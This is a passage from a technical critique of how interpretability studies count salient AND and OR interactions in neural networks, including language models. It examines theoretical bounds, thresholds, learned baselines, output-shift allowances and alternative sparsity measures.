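The threshold τ is in the denominator of the bound because each salient interaction has a strength of at least τ. If the absolute effects add up to 12 times the strongest one, at most 240 interactions can reach 5 percent of the strongest, and at most 120 can reach 10 percent. Halving the threshold doubles the bound, regardless of how the actual count changes.

The bound also loosens when positive and negative effects cancel. If η(k) is 0.1, the absolute effects add up to ten times the net sum, so a limit on the net sum allows ten times as many salient interactions. On their project page, Ren and colleagues state the conclusion only for cases where the effects do not fully cancel.

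Later work suggests that strong cancellation is common in language models. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains an existing model further on example answers. They found that fine-tuning first removed many high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects almost entirely cancelled, and that similar ones emerged later. Their measure of cancellation combines all orders, so it is not exactly η(k), but the bound is weakest when effects cancel in this way. Zhang and colleagues still cite the three assumptions as reasons to expect few interactions, as do Lou and colleagues.

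The bounds in the table, from 184 to 293, are four to seven times the counts. This comparison does not test the theorem. Dividing |A(k)| by |η(k)| gives the sum of the absolute effects of order k, so the total bound is the total strength of all interactions divided by the threshold. A researcher has to calculate every effect to evaluate this bound, and can then count the salient ones directly.

The bounds do give the total strength, however. It is 9.9 times the strongest effect for OPT-1.3B, 14.7 times for LLaMA-7B, 9.2 times for Aquila-7B and 22.9 times for the tabular network. At a 1 percent threshold, the same totals would give bounds of 989, 1,466 and 921 for the three language models. Only 1,023 interactions exist, so these bounds would barely limit the count.

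The assumptions do not guarantee a low count for ten units. The earlier version of the paper required M to be much smaller than n, but the experiment used M = 9 and n = 10. For example, a model with diminishing returns could output the natural logarithm of 1 + m when m words are present. The first word adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. Raising the output for all ten words from 2.40 to 2.43 makes the ten-word interaction exactly zero.

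This function meets all three assumptions with p = 1. Effects of the same order are all equal, so none cancel within an order. Their sizes are 0.69 for single words, 0.29 for pairs and 0.17 for triples, falling gradually to 0.041 for sets of nine. The 5 percent cut-off is 0.035, so all 1,022 remaining interactions are salient. The theorem's bound is about 3,200, which is correct but higher than the number of possible interactions.

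Ren and colleagues expect many interactions in several cases, including noisy outputs, periodic functions and OR relationships among many units. Diminishing returns resemble an OR relationship, because each additional unit adds less once others are present. The researchers argue that such cases break the first assumption, but with M = 9 that assumption rules out very little. The theorem is more informative when M is small compared with n, although a small M already limits the count. With ten units and M = 3, only 175 interactions are possible.

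The averages of 29 to 51 are therefore mainly an experimental result. They show that the three models did not respond to the ten words as the function above would, and the theorem alone could not have shown this.

### Whether the discarded effects are zero

In Appendix F, Ren and colleagues defend the threshold by arguing that most effects below it are exactly zero. They say that the outputs in the formula for a combination of words cancel completely if the network does not use that combination, and that the effect should be considerable if it does. A tiny non-zero effect would require a long sum of outputs to almost cancel by coincidence, which they consider unrealistic. If they are right, the exact threshold hardly matters, because very few effects fall just below it.

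The function with diminishing returns is a counterexample. At a 10 percent threshold, 637 of its interactions are salient, and the other 385 are between 5.8 and 9.9 percent as strong as the strongest. These weaker interactions are not a coincidence, since any output that responds smoothly to the amount of evidence can have them.

The argument also fits poorly with the paper's own strength curves, which fall roughly exponentially. If 40 interactions are above a threshold of 5 percent of the strongest, an exponential curve has another 21 between 1 and 5 percent, and 30 more between 0.1 and 1 percent. The remaining 932 are below 0.1 percent. So even if most discarded effects are practically zero, the count can still depend on the threshold, because moving the threshold adds or removes the effects near it.

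The reported bounds provide a rough check on the shape of the curves. Each bound is the total strength divided by the threshold, so an exponential curve and a power-law curve with the same count would give different bounds.

| | Reported bound | Exponential curve | Power-law curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 198 | 195 | 218 |
| LLaMA-7B | 293 | 341 | 358 |
| Aquila-7B | 184 | 205 | 226 |
| Tabular network | 229 | 237 | 425 |

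An exponential curve clearly fits the tabular network better than a power law does. It also fits the language models better, though the two predictions are closer there. If the language models' curves are exponential, a 1 percent threshold would raise the average counts moderately, from 29, 51 and 30 to about 44, 77 and 46. A power law would give a much larger increase.

Noise is a further problem for the claim that the effects are exactly zero. Ren and colleagues say that the outputs cancel only if the network adds no random noise to them. Before counting, they removed estimated noise using a method that also minimizes the total strength of the interactions. Some of the near-zero effects may therefore result from this method.

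Shen and colleagues' results for OPT-1.3B also suggest that weaker interactions matter. They approximated the model's outputs on masked sentences with the strongest 50, 100, 150 and 200 interactions, and the error usually fell as they added more. If all but about 30 effects were zero, adding interactions beyond the first 50 would not have changed the error. Ren and colleagues tested the same model on different sentences, so these results do not show how many interactions they missed.

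## Extraction methods tuned to give fewer interactions

Researchers have also adjusted the extraction method so that it gives fewer strong effects for the same network and input. They have searched for better baseline values, added OR interactions, and allowed small changes to the outputs before calculating the effects. The averages of 29 to 51 for language models already reflect such changes to the outputs.

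### Learned baseline values

Ren, Li and colleagues started with black pixels as the baseline for handwritten digits and the dataset mean for tables and text. They then adjusted these baseline values to minimize the sum of all absolute effects. They consider this safe because the full set of effects reconstructs every output exactly, whatever the baseline.

They kept the search close to its starting point. In the reported experiment, they capped the squared distance between a learned baseline and the variable's mean at 1 percent of the variance, so a baseline could move by at most a tenth of a standard deviation.

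Even a move this small can change the count. Suppose a network's output is the product of ten inputs. Each input is 1 in the case being explained and has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset. With the means as baselines, the interaction among all ten inputs has the strongest effect, 2.59. Each of the ten sets of nine inputs has an effect 9 percent as strong, and all other effects are below 1 percent of that maximum, so 11 interactions are salient. If the baselines move to 0, only the ten-input interaction remains. The total of the absolute effects falls from 6.2 to 1, so the search would favour this move.

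A smaller total doesn't always mean a lower count, though. If the means were +0.1, there would again be 11 salient interactions, but their effects would all be positive and add up to the output of 1. Moving the baselines to 0 would reduce the count to one but leave the total at 1, so minimizing the total would not favor that move. The total mainly measures how much positive and negative effects cancel, which is only loosely related to the number of interactions.

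Ren, Li and colleagues tested the learned baselines on a five-layer network and 20 samples from the television news dataset. They plotted a histogram of effect strengths relative to the strongest effect. They found that the learned baselines usually gave fewer strong effects than the means did, but they don't state how many fewer. Because each strength is measured relative to the strongest effect, some of the change could also come from an increase in that effect.

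Researchers have no particular reason to use the mean to represent a missing input, so learning a better baseline is reasonable. But if they choose baselines to make the effects sparse, the sparsity is partly a result of that choice. A fair comparison with an untrained network would search for that network's baselines in the same way.

### The ratio of explained effects

Ren, Li and colleagues' estimate that 10 to 100 interactions are enough for most networks does not come from the 5 percent rule. They removed effects one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal left the smallest squared error over all masked inputs. To show how much the remaining set Ω explained, they used the ratio

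R = Σ|I(S)| / (Σ|I(S)| + |Δ|), with both sums over the sets S in Ω,

where Δ is the output for the unmasked input minus the sum of the retained effects. If R is close to 1, the retained effects seem to explain almost everything.

R's weakness is that Δ measures the error only on the unmasked input, where omitted effects can cancel. In the "not too bad" example, suppose a researcher keeps only "not, bad" (3.4) and "bad" (−2.1). They sum to 1.3 and the true output is 1.4, so R is 5.5/5.6, or 98 percent. The omitted effects sum to only 0.1, but their combined absolute strength is 1.9, about a quarter of the total. When "bad" is masked, leaving "not too", the retained effects predict 0, while the true output is −0.6.

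The parity function is a more extreme case. With ten units, the strongest effect is −1,024, and each set of nine units has an effect of 512. Keeping the strongest effect and two of the nine-unit effects gives a sum of 0, 1 away from the true output of −1. R is then 99.95 percent with three interactions out of 1,024. The function is about as far from sparse as possible, but R alone would not show this. Ren, Li and colleagues' removal procedure would probably not choose these three interactions, because it takes the errors on all masked inputs into account.

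In a further test of learned baselines, Ren, Li and colleagues counted the fewest interactions needed to bring R above 70 percent, and this number fell as the search for baselines progressed. The squared error over all masked inputs, which they already used to choose the interactions, would be a better standard than R for this count.

### Why OR interactions shorten some descriptions

The formula for I(S) measures AND interactions, which are an inefficient way to describe a network that responds to any one of several inputs. Suppose an image contains ten patches of blue sky and a network adds 1 to its output if it sees at least one of them. Each single patch has an effect of 1. Two patches together also add only 1, so each pair needs an effect of −1 to correct the double counting. Each set of three then needs +1, and the signs keep alternating for larger sets. All 1,023 non-empty sets have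 effects of the same size, so all are salient at any relative threshold below 100 percent. A single OR interaction among the ten patches describes the same behaviour.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, introduced a way to extract both kinds together. Their example is a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", where either word is enough to make the review negative. The OR effect of a non-empty set S is

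I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_(N∖T)), summed over all subsets T of S,

where N is the set of all units, so that x_(N∖T) is the input with only the units in T masked. This is the AND formula with the roles of "kept" and "masked" exchanged, apart from the sign. The exchange works in both directions: an AND relationship among ten units would need 1,023 OR effects.

To use both kinds, Li and Zhang divide each output into two parts:

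- AND part: 0.5 · v(x_T) + γ_T
- OR part: 0.5 · v(x_T) − γ_T

Li and Zhang split each output v(x_T) into two parts, using a number γ_T to set the split. They apply the AND formula to the first part and the OR formula to the second. The two parts add up to v(x_T) for any value of γ_T, so every choice reconstructs all the outputs exactly. With ten units, there are 1,024 values of γ to choose and 2,046 possible interactions instead of 1,023. Li and Zhang choose the values that minimize the sum of the absolute values of all AND and OR effects. Papers from 2026, such as *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, still use this method.

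An OR interaction links single units, so it doesn't cover alternatives that are themselves combinations of units. One test function in Ren, Li and colleagues' paper is true if units 1 and 2 are present, or units 2, 3 and 4, or units 3 and 5. A person would describe this with three patterns. The AND formula gives seven effects of equal size because it includes a correction for every overlap, and no single OR interaction can replace them.

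### One smallest total, many possible counts

Minimizing the total often gives a sensible answer. For an OR relationship between two units, the OR description has a total of 1 and the AND description has a total of 3, so the search selects the shorter OR description. In other cases, many descriptions share the smallest total but contain different numbers of interactions.

Suppose a network recognizes a dog if it sees at least two of three parts: ears, eyes and nose. The output is 1 with two or three parts and 0 otherwise. No combination of AND and OR effects has a total below 5, but all of these have a total of exactly 5:

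| Description | Effects | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| AND only | three pairs at 1, all three parts at −2 | 4 |
| OR only | three pairs at 1, all three parts at −2 | 4 |
| Single parts with corrections | three parts at 1, AND of all three at −1, OR of all three at −1 | 5 |
| Half AND, half OR | six pairs at 0.5, AND of all three at −1, OR of all three at −1 | 8 |
| Mixture of all kinds | three parts and six pairs at 1/3, AND of all three at −1, OR of all three at −1 | 11 |

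Every effect in the table passes the 5 percent threshold. The same network could therefore have 4 or 11 salient interactions, depending on where the search stops.

In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that this problem is severe in two real networks, a smaller and a larger version of the language model BERT that they had trained further to classify film reviews. They ran the search twice on each model, with different random starting values for γ, and compared the 100 strongest AND interactions and the 100 strongest OR interactions from each run. In the smaller model, the two runs shared only 10.9 percent of the AND interactions and 16.2 percent of the OR interactions. In the larger model, they shared 17.8 and 20.9 percent.

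These overlaps are close to chance. With ten units, two random selections of 100 sets from 1,023 would share 9.8 percent of their sets on average. The strongest 100 probably include many weak interactions, so the top 20 alone might overlap more. Even so, the low overlap makes it hard to treat an individual interaction from such a search as a fact about the network.

The total is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions in γ, so it is convex, and every local minimum is also a global one. Chen and colleagues therefore can't be quite right that the disagreement arises because the search can end in different local minima with similar totals. The two runs must either have reached exact ties, as in the table above, or have stopped before reaching the minimum. Li and Zhang usually start from zero, which makes the result repeatable but does not show which of the tied descriptions is right.

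To reduce the ambiguity, Chen and colleagues searched for interactions in two networks at once and penalized shared interactions less than different ones. For one example sentence, the two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions under this search, compared with 16 when the ordinary search was used on the same models and sentence. Some of the increase may reflect shared knowledge that the ordinary search missed, but the new search directly favors shared interactions, so we would expect more overlap anyway.

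### The comparison with plain AND effects

Chen and colleagues also compared the strength curves of AND-OR interactions with those of plain AND effects (Harsanyi dividends) in three pairs of networks: the BERT models, LLaMA and OPT-1.3B on SQuAD text, and two classifiers for handwritten digits. They found the AND-OR interactions were sparser. Their own method for finding shared interactions gave slightly less sparse results than the ordinary AND-OR search, but still sparser than plain AND effects. They give curves on a logarithmic scale and no counts.

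Two details of the comparison favour the AND-OR methods. The AND-OR search produces twice as many effects, so Chen and colleagues listed every plain AND effect twice to make the curves equally long. If a network had 40 salient AND effects, its curve would show 80. They also let both AND-OR methods remove small amounts of noise from the outputs, which the formula for plain effects doesn't do. The curves therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from OR interactions.

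They did run a better test of fidelity than the ratio R. For film reviews of 15 tokens, they treated every token as a unit and compared BERT's outputs on all 32,768 masked versions of each review with reconstructions from the salient interactions alone. They report that the fit was good but give no average error.

### Shifting outputs by up to 4 percent

Small irregularities in the outputs can create many high-order effects, as the calculations with random noise showed. Li and Zhang therefore let the search change each output slightly while it minimizes the total. They describe this as trading a little accuracy for a more concise explanation, and suggest limiting the change to 5 percent of the difference between the unmasked and fully masked outputs. Ren, Gao and colleagues used a limit of 4 percent, and Chen and colleagues used 2 percent. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues still included such a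 step in 2026.

Ren, Gao and colleagues used this allowance with only AND interactions when they counted interactions in language models. The total change in their Aquila-7B sentences was at least 3 in log odds, so the allowance for each output was at least 0.12 in either direction. A shift of 0.12 multiplies or divides the odds by 1.13.

That small change, made to many outputs, can add up to a large change in an effect. The effect of a set of five words is calculated by adding and subtracting 32 outputs, and the search can change all of them except the output for the fully masked input. Together, these changes can shift the effect by up to 1.24 times the total change in output. The search can't shift every set's effect this much at once, because each output contributes to many effects.

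The function with diminishing returns, whose output is the natural logarithm of 1 + m when m of ten words are present, shows both the benefit and the danger. With OR effects alone, it has 66 salient interactions. Raising the unmasked output by 1.5 percent, with the other 1,023 outputs unchanged, increases that number to 1,022. Few people would want a description to depend so heavily on a small change in one output, and an allowance of 2 percent is enough to reverse the increase.

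With AND effects alone, all 1,023 interactions of the original function are salient. The total change in output is 2.40, so a 4 percent allowance lets each output move by 0.096. This is enough to replace the logarithm with a function in which each word has an effect of 0.63, each pair −0.16, each set of three 0.028, and every larger set zero:

| Words present | Original output | Adjusted output |
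|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.83 |
| 6 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| 7 | 2.08 | 2.03 |
| 8 | 2.20 | 2.13 |
| 9 | 2.30 | 2.26 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 2.46 |

The total of the absolute effects falls from about 110 to 17. The 5 percent cut-off is now 0.0315, so the ten words and 45 pairs are salient, while the 120 sets of three fall just below it. This reduces the count from 1,023 to 55. A real search might find somewhat different values, since other adjustments can give a slightly lower total, but it would change them in the same direction.

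LLaMA-7B's average of 51 is close to this figure. The low averages for language models would rule out a response like the logarithm if they came from unadjusted outputs, but they don't rule it out because they were computed with the allowance. Counting interactions for the same sentences with and without the allowance would show how much of the sparsity is present without it.

The adjusted function also shows that the allowance and the threshold introduce separate errors. All 175 non-zero effects reproduce every original output to within 3 percent of the total change, but the 55 salient ones alone give −0.9 for the unmasked input, where the original output is 2.40. Limiting the adjustment to 4 percent therefore does not guarantee that the salient interactions are accurate to within 4 percent.

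### The case for searching, and the controls

Chen and colleagues use Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest adequate explanation is usually the best, to justify searching for sparse interactions. This is a good argument if the aim is to summarize a network's behaviour. A description that uses a tenth as many effects and stays within a few percent of every output is more useful than an exact one, particularly since nobody needs to know the network's exact output for a sentence with half its words missing.

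The argument is weaker if the aim is to show that networks have few interactions, because the count then comes from a search for sparse descriptions. With ten units, the search can adjust 1,024 values of γ and about as many small shifts to describe 1,024 outputs. Even without the shifts, any set of outputs, including dice rolls, has an AND-OR description with the smallest possible total in which at least half of the 2,046 effects are exactly zero. A long flat section at the end of a strength curve is therefore weak evidence about the network.

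In 2021, Ren, Li and colleagues did not fit the effects directly because they argued that automatically optimized values would lack a clear meaning. Instead, they computed the effects with the Harsanyi formula and then only removed some of them. The AND-OR method also uses such formulas, but it applies them to two parts of the output that come from an optimization.

The best available control is to run the same AND-OR search on untrained networks. Ren, Zhang and colleagues did this with image classifiers, a BERT model and a network for point clouds, and found the same early shift from medium to low orders as Zhang, Lin and colleagues. The search therefore does not make every network appear to rely on a few simple interactions. But this study, too, reports interaction strengths by order and gives no counts for untrained networks.

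Ren, Li and colleagues also tested the plain AND formula on functions with known patterns. They generated 100 functions of ten variables, each with 10 to 100 terms such as "x₃ times x₄ times x₅", and the strongest effects matched the terms perfectly. This confirms that the formula finds the right sets when the function is a sum of AND terms. The test is weaker evidence about counts, because the researchers specified how many patterns to select.

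A more demanding control would use shuffled outputs. A researcher would assign a trained network's 1,024 outputs at random to the masked inputs and repeat the search with the same allowance and threshold. The shuffled outputs would have the same range and spread as the real ones but no meaningful relation to the words. If the count rose from 40 to 600, the original low count would mostly reflect the network, whereas a rise to only 80 would mean that most of the apparent sparsity came from the search.

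## Counts from 2026 with other thresholds and normalizations

Several studies from 2026 counted interactions in newer networks and used other rules for deciding which ones are salient. Zhang, Ren and Lou report averages of 10.2 to 79.1 salient interactions per input, using a threshold that does not depend on the strongest interaction. Other studies compare each interaction's effect with the strongest effect in a whole dataset, or keep a fixed percentage of all effects. These rules can give quite different counts for the same network.

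### The networks and the candidates

| | Networks | Inputs | Units | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 | 1,000 ImageNet photographs | 10 patches | 2,048 |
| Text | Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), distilled DeepSeek-R1 models (1.5 to 14 billion), Phi-4 | 100 sentences | 10 words or phrases | 2,048 |
| Point clouds | PointNet | 100 motorbikes | 9 parts | 1,024 |

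The researchers used one photograph from each of the 1,000 categories that the image networks choose among. That choice is much harder than the two-way decisions in most of Li and Zhang's experiments, so the low counts are not limited to easy problems.

Counting AND and OR interactions separately doubles the number of candidates, which halves the percentage for any given count. LLaMA-7B's earlier average of 51 interactions was 5 percent of 1,024 candidates but would be 2.5 percent of 2,048.

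For a single unit, AND and OR interactions are equivalent because both take effect when that unit is present. A word with an effect of 1 can therefore be counted once, with an effect of 1, or twice, as an AND and an OR interaction with effects of 0.5 each. Both options have the same total effect, so searching for the smallest total doesn't favor either. Ten single-word effects could count as ten interactions or twenty, which is a large difference when the lowest published average is 10.2.

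### Two percent of the output change

Zhang, Ren and Lou treat an interaction as salient if its absolute effect exceeds

ε = 0.02 · average of |v(x) − v(x_∅)|,

where x_∅ is the input with all units masked and the average is over a model's inputs. If masking all ten words changes the log odds by 6 on average, the threshold is 0.12 for every sentence.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues used the rule before the 2026 study, with 3 percent in 2024, and *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 2 percent. The 2025 formula averages the change with its sign, so the threshold is smaller when adding the units lowers the output for some inputs. For two inputs with changes of +6 and −2, the signed average gives a threshold of 0.04, while averaging absolute values would give 0.08.

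An invented strength curve shows how this rule differs from a threshold of 5 percent of the strongest effect. The strongest interaction has an effect of 4, and each later one is 10 percent weaker than the one before. The last two columns change this one input and leave the model's average output change unchanged.

| Rule | Original curve | Strongest effect doubled | All effects a quarter as strong |
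|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the strongest effect | 29 | 22 | 29 |
| 2% of an average output change of 6 | 34 | 34 | 21 |
| 2% of an average output change of 2 | 44 | 44 | 31 |

The main oddity of the relative rule is that strengthening one interaction can make others stop counting. The absolute rule avoids this but gives lower counts for inputs to which the network responds weakly. That seems reasonable for finding which interactions noticeably change the output, but less so for counting the patterns that make up the response to a particular input.

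The two thresholds are equal when the strongest effect is 40 percent of the average output change. If the strongest effect is larger, the 2 percent rule counts at least as many interactions as the other rule. Converting a published count from one rule to the other would require the average output change and the individual effects. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 percent matters less. On the original curve with an average change of 6, it lowers the count from 34 to 30.

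### One number for the threshold and the fitting error

Zhang, Ren and Lou also use ε as the permitted fitting error. They search for the AND and OR effects with the smallest total absolute strength that reproduce every masked output to within ε. Using the same number for both purposes makes some sense, because removing one interaction with an effect no larger than ε from an otherwise exact description changes no output by more than ε. Removing several can change an output by more than ε, since their effects can add up.

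Interactions somewhat above the threshold are uncertain too. Suppose ε is 0.12 and a network responds only when two words appear together, with an effect of 0.36. The search may describe this as a joint effect of 0.24, which leaves an error of 0.12 when both words are present. It may instead give each word an effect of 0.12 and use no joint effect, which also keeps every output within the tolerance and has the same total strength of 0.24. The first description has one salient interaction and the second has none, because 0.12 does not exceed the threshold.

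The study includes a revised theorem about why counts should be low. The theorem no longer assumes that high-order interactions vanish, but it requires the average output to rise as more units are present, without abrupt changes in the size of the steps. It bounds the count by M/(ηε). M is the smallest possible total, given the average outputs, when the signed effects are summed within each order and the absolute values of those sums are added. η is the share of total strength that remains after positive and negative effects of the same order cancel.

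The researchers measured an average η of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks. With the full output change scaled to 1, the effects must sum to at least 0.98, so M must be at least 0.98 too. With ε at 0.02, the bound is at least 130 for a typical sentence and 198 for a typical photograph. Like the earlier theorem, this one allows counts well above the published averages, the highest of which here is 79.1.

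### Reproducing every output with 100 interactions

To test how much the discarded effects matter, Zhang, Ren and Lou kept only the 100 strongest effects for each input. They added a bias term, a constant equal to the average remaining error, and compared the predictions with the network's outputs on all masked versions of the input. Their measure was the coefficient of determination,

R² = 1 − Σ(v − ĥ)² / Σ(v − v̄)²,

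where ĥ is the prediction, v̄ is the average output for that input, and both sums cover all inputs and all their masked versions. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and always predicting the input's average output gives 0.

The result was 0.997 ± 0.002 across models, so the root-mean-square error is about 5.5 percent of the standard deviation of the masked outputs (√(1 − 0.997) ≈ 0.055).

This is much better evidence of sparsity than a count above a threshold, because R² falls if the discarded effects are individually weak but add up to a large error. The parity function's 386 salient effects would give a negative R². If the 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers, a least-squares fit with a bias and 100 terms chosen in advance would explain only about 10 percent of their variance on average. Choosing the terms to fit the outputs would raise R², but not anywhere near 0.997.

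What the test lacks is a comparison with simpler descriptions. In many networks, the effects of individual words or patches may already account for most of the variance. The logarithm function with diminishing returns shows how far this can go. All 1,023 of its plain AND effects are salient, yet least-squares fits with far fewer terms come close:

| Terms, in addition to a bias | R² |
|---|---|
| 10 single words | 0.953 |
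| 10 single words and 45 pairs | 0.994 |

Of the variance explained by 100 interactions at an R² of 0.997, joint effects would add less than 5 percentage points if single units alone reached 0.95, but about 50 if they reached only 0.50. The most useful number to publish alongside the 0.997 would be the R² of the ten single-unit effects, refitted with a bias. Values for the top 10, 20 and 50 interactions would also help.

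The 100 retained interactions would help partly because 100 is more than any of the average counts. For the model with an average of 10.2 salient interactions, the test retains almost ten times as many, and most of the extra ones are below the salience threshold. The result supports the claim that 100 interactions are enough, but doesn't show that 10 are.

The unmasked input has little influence on R² because it is only one of 1,024 versions. If every other prediction were exact, an R² of 0.997 would still allow an error of 1.75 standard deviations on the unmasked input. If ten words each added the same amount to the output, that error would be 28 percent of the full output change. There's no reason to expect such an extreme case, but the error on the unmasked input should be reported separately.

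Adding the squared errors over all inputs also gives most of the weight to inputs whose masked outputs vary most. Suppose the masked outputs have a standard deviation of 10 for one sentence and 1 for another. If the first fit is perfect and the second has an R² of only 0.70, the combined R² is still 0.997. Averaging the separate R² values, or reporting the lowest few, would reveal the poor fit.

### Counts across model sizes

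Zhang, Ren and Lou considered whether small networks might encode fewer interactions, or might encode more because poor training leaves redundant ones behind. They found that sparsity "remained relatively stable across all model sizes" and concluded that it is not a by-product of size.

The evidence for this is a set of strength curves. The text gives the lowest and highest averages across all models, which differ by a factor of almost eight, but not which models they belong to. Much of that difference could be between image networks and language models, while counts within one family could be similar. The five Qwen2.5 models would allow a good test because they share a design and range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their averages, with the variation between sentences, would show whether the count changes with model size.

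Some of the stability may come from the measurement. Every language model has ten input units and 2,048 candidates, and the same kind of search is used to find a sparse description of each model. Each model also has its own threshold. If a larger model's average output change were 12 instead of 6, its threshold would rise from 0.12 to 0.24, and the count for the invented curve would fall from 34 to 27 even though every interaction kept the same strength. The output is also the log odds of the model's own predicted next token, so the interactions in two models may explain different tokens for the same sentence.

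Models with similar counts can also have different interactions. Lou and colleagues compared pairs of language models on the same prompts and target tokens, with ten words per prompt. They counted an interaction as shared if both models had it and its effect had the same sign in both. On average, a model shared 2 to 22 interactions with its partner and had 58 to 78 that the partner lacked. The shared interactions were stronger, and between relatively advanced models they accounted for about 61 to 77 percent of the prediction score by the researchers' measure.

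Lou and colleagues regard the non-shared interactions as noise-like, partly because their positive and negative effects mostly cancel. If they are right, most of the interactions counted for each model are noise, and a stable count of 60 to 100 would be a poor measure of how many meaningful patterns the models use.

Zhang, Ren and Lou trained two VGG-16 image networks on separate halves of the same dataset and checked which of the first network's salient interactions were also salient in the second. By strength, these shared interactions made up 42.7 percent of the first network's positive effects and 31.6 percent of its negative effects. The share was above 70 percent for interactions with a single input unit and about a third for those with six.

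Interactions recurred more often between inputs of the same class. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0 percent of the salient interactions in a face image and 68.7 percent of those in a motorbike image. Nine units give 1,022 AND and OR interactions, so 100 chosen at random would cover about 10 percent. This is good evidence that the salient interactions are related to the task, but it does not determine their number, because both the dictionary and its coverage depend on ε.

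### Dividing by the strongest effect in a dataset

To illustrate sparsity, Lou and colleagues sampled 20 prompts for each combination of model and dataset, pooled the interactions from all 20, and divided every effect by the strongest one in the pool. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues did the same in their study of fine-tuning. Both papers attribute this normalization to Ren, Gao and colleagues, who instead divided each input's effects by the strongest effect for that input.

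The difference matters when some inputs produce much stronger effects than others. For example, two sentences might have strongest effects of 10 and 1, with each later effect in both sentences 10 percent weaker than the one before. For the absolute rule, this example assumes output changes of 15 and 1.5.

| Rule | First sentence | Second sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the sentence's own strongest effect | 29 | 29 | 29 |
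| 5% of the strongest effect in the dataset | 29 | 7 | 18 |
| 2% of the average output change | 39 | 18 | 28.5 |
| Strongest 3% of 2,048 effects | 61 | 61 | 61 |

Under the dataset rule, the second sentence loses 22 interactions only because the first is in the same pool. Adding a third sentence with a strongest effect of 40 would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 2, leaving the first sentence with 16 salient interactions and the second with none. Adding inputs can raise the maximum effect but not lower it, so pooled curves will tend to look sparser as the sample grows.

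Dataset normalization is useful because it shows that an effect of 0.2 is equally large in both sentences, which dividing by each sentence's own maximum hides. But the strongest effect among 20 prompts is an unstable unit, because a single unusual prompt can determine it. An average over inputs, as in the 2 percent rule, is less sensitive to unusual prompts.

The pooled curves in the two papers drop steeply at first but do not give a count. Lou and colleagues use a threshold τ in selecting salient interactions but do not state its value, so other researchers can't reproduce their counts exactly. Both papers say that an input typically has 50 to 150 interactions. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues cite Ren, Gao and colleagues for this range, but the averages in that work were 29 to 51 for language models and 54 for the tabular network.

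### Keeping a fixed percentage

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* rescales the absolute effects for each input so that the weakest is 0 and the strongest is 1, then applies a salience threshold of 0.1. The weakest effect is usually close to zero, so this threshold is nearly the same as 10 percent of the strongest effect. To test fidelity, the paper instead reconstructs the masked outputs from the top 3 or 5 percent of all interactions. It describes the remaining error as minimal and shows it in a plot.

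A fixed percentage determines the count in advance, so only the error can be evidence of sparsity, not the count. The same percentage also gives more interactions as the input grows. For ten units, the top 3 and 5 percent are 61 and 102 interactions. The paper's main example is a multiple-choice question with nine words in the question and four in the options. These 13 units have 16,384 AND and OR candidates, so the top 3 percent are 491 interactions and the top 5 percent are 819, many more than a few dozen. Adding a word that the model ignores would double both numbers.

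The paper also contains one of the few systematic tests of a threshold in this literature. It ranks 50 language models by how much their salient interactions change when the prompt's formatting changes, for example from "Answer:" to "ANSWER:". The researchers repeated the ranking at 16 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.20. The average rank correlation between thresholds was 0.99, and the ten least sensitive models were nearly the same each time.

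Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 lowered some models' scores and raised others. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 1.328 to 1.222, while Mistral-7B-v0.3 rose from 1.720 to 1.779. Some neighbouring models swapped ranks. Qwen3-4B was slightly less sensitive than Llama-2-13B-Chat at 0.05 (1.555 against 1.559) but clearly more sensitive at 0.20 (1.572 against 1.514).

These are sensitivity scores, not counts, so they don't show how the number of interactions changes with the threshold. They suggest that comparisons between models can be robust even when absolute values are not. The researchers justify their range of thresholds with a sharp bend in the strength curve, which they think separates salient interactions from noise. But an exponential curve also appears to bend on an ordinary plot. On the invented curve above, thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 percent give 29, 22 and 19 interactions.

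### Measuring sparsity without a threshold

Sparsity can be measured without choosing a threshold. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". They divided each input's effects by its strongest one for their plots, but measured sparsity with two quantities that do not depend on this scaling.

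The first is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all interactions are equally strong and close to 1 if a few have almost all the strength. The second is the Shannon entropy of the strengths after dividing each by their total. It is low when the strength is concentrated in a few interactions. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of interactions, which is 20 if 20 interactions have equal strength and the rest have none.

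The effective number is 3.9 for "not too bad", where five interactions exceed the 5 percent threshold, and about 26 for the invented curve, where 29 do. A slight change in an effect can make a threshold count jump, whereas the effective number changes smoothly. The Gini coefficient is less suitable for comparing inputs of different lengths. Adding a fourth word with no effect to "not too bad" creates eight new interactions, all zero, which raise the coefficient from 0.57 to 0.80 but leave the effective number at 3.9.

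Wang and colleagues found higher Gini coefficients and lower entropy in distilled models than in the original student models or in students with ordinary fine-tuning, which shows that training can change sparsity. Within one model family and one set of inputs, this comparison is more informative than a count at a single threshold.

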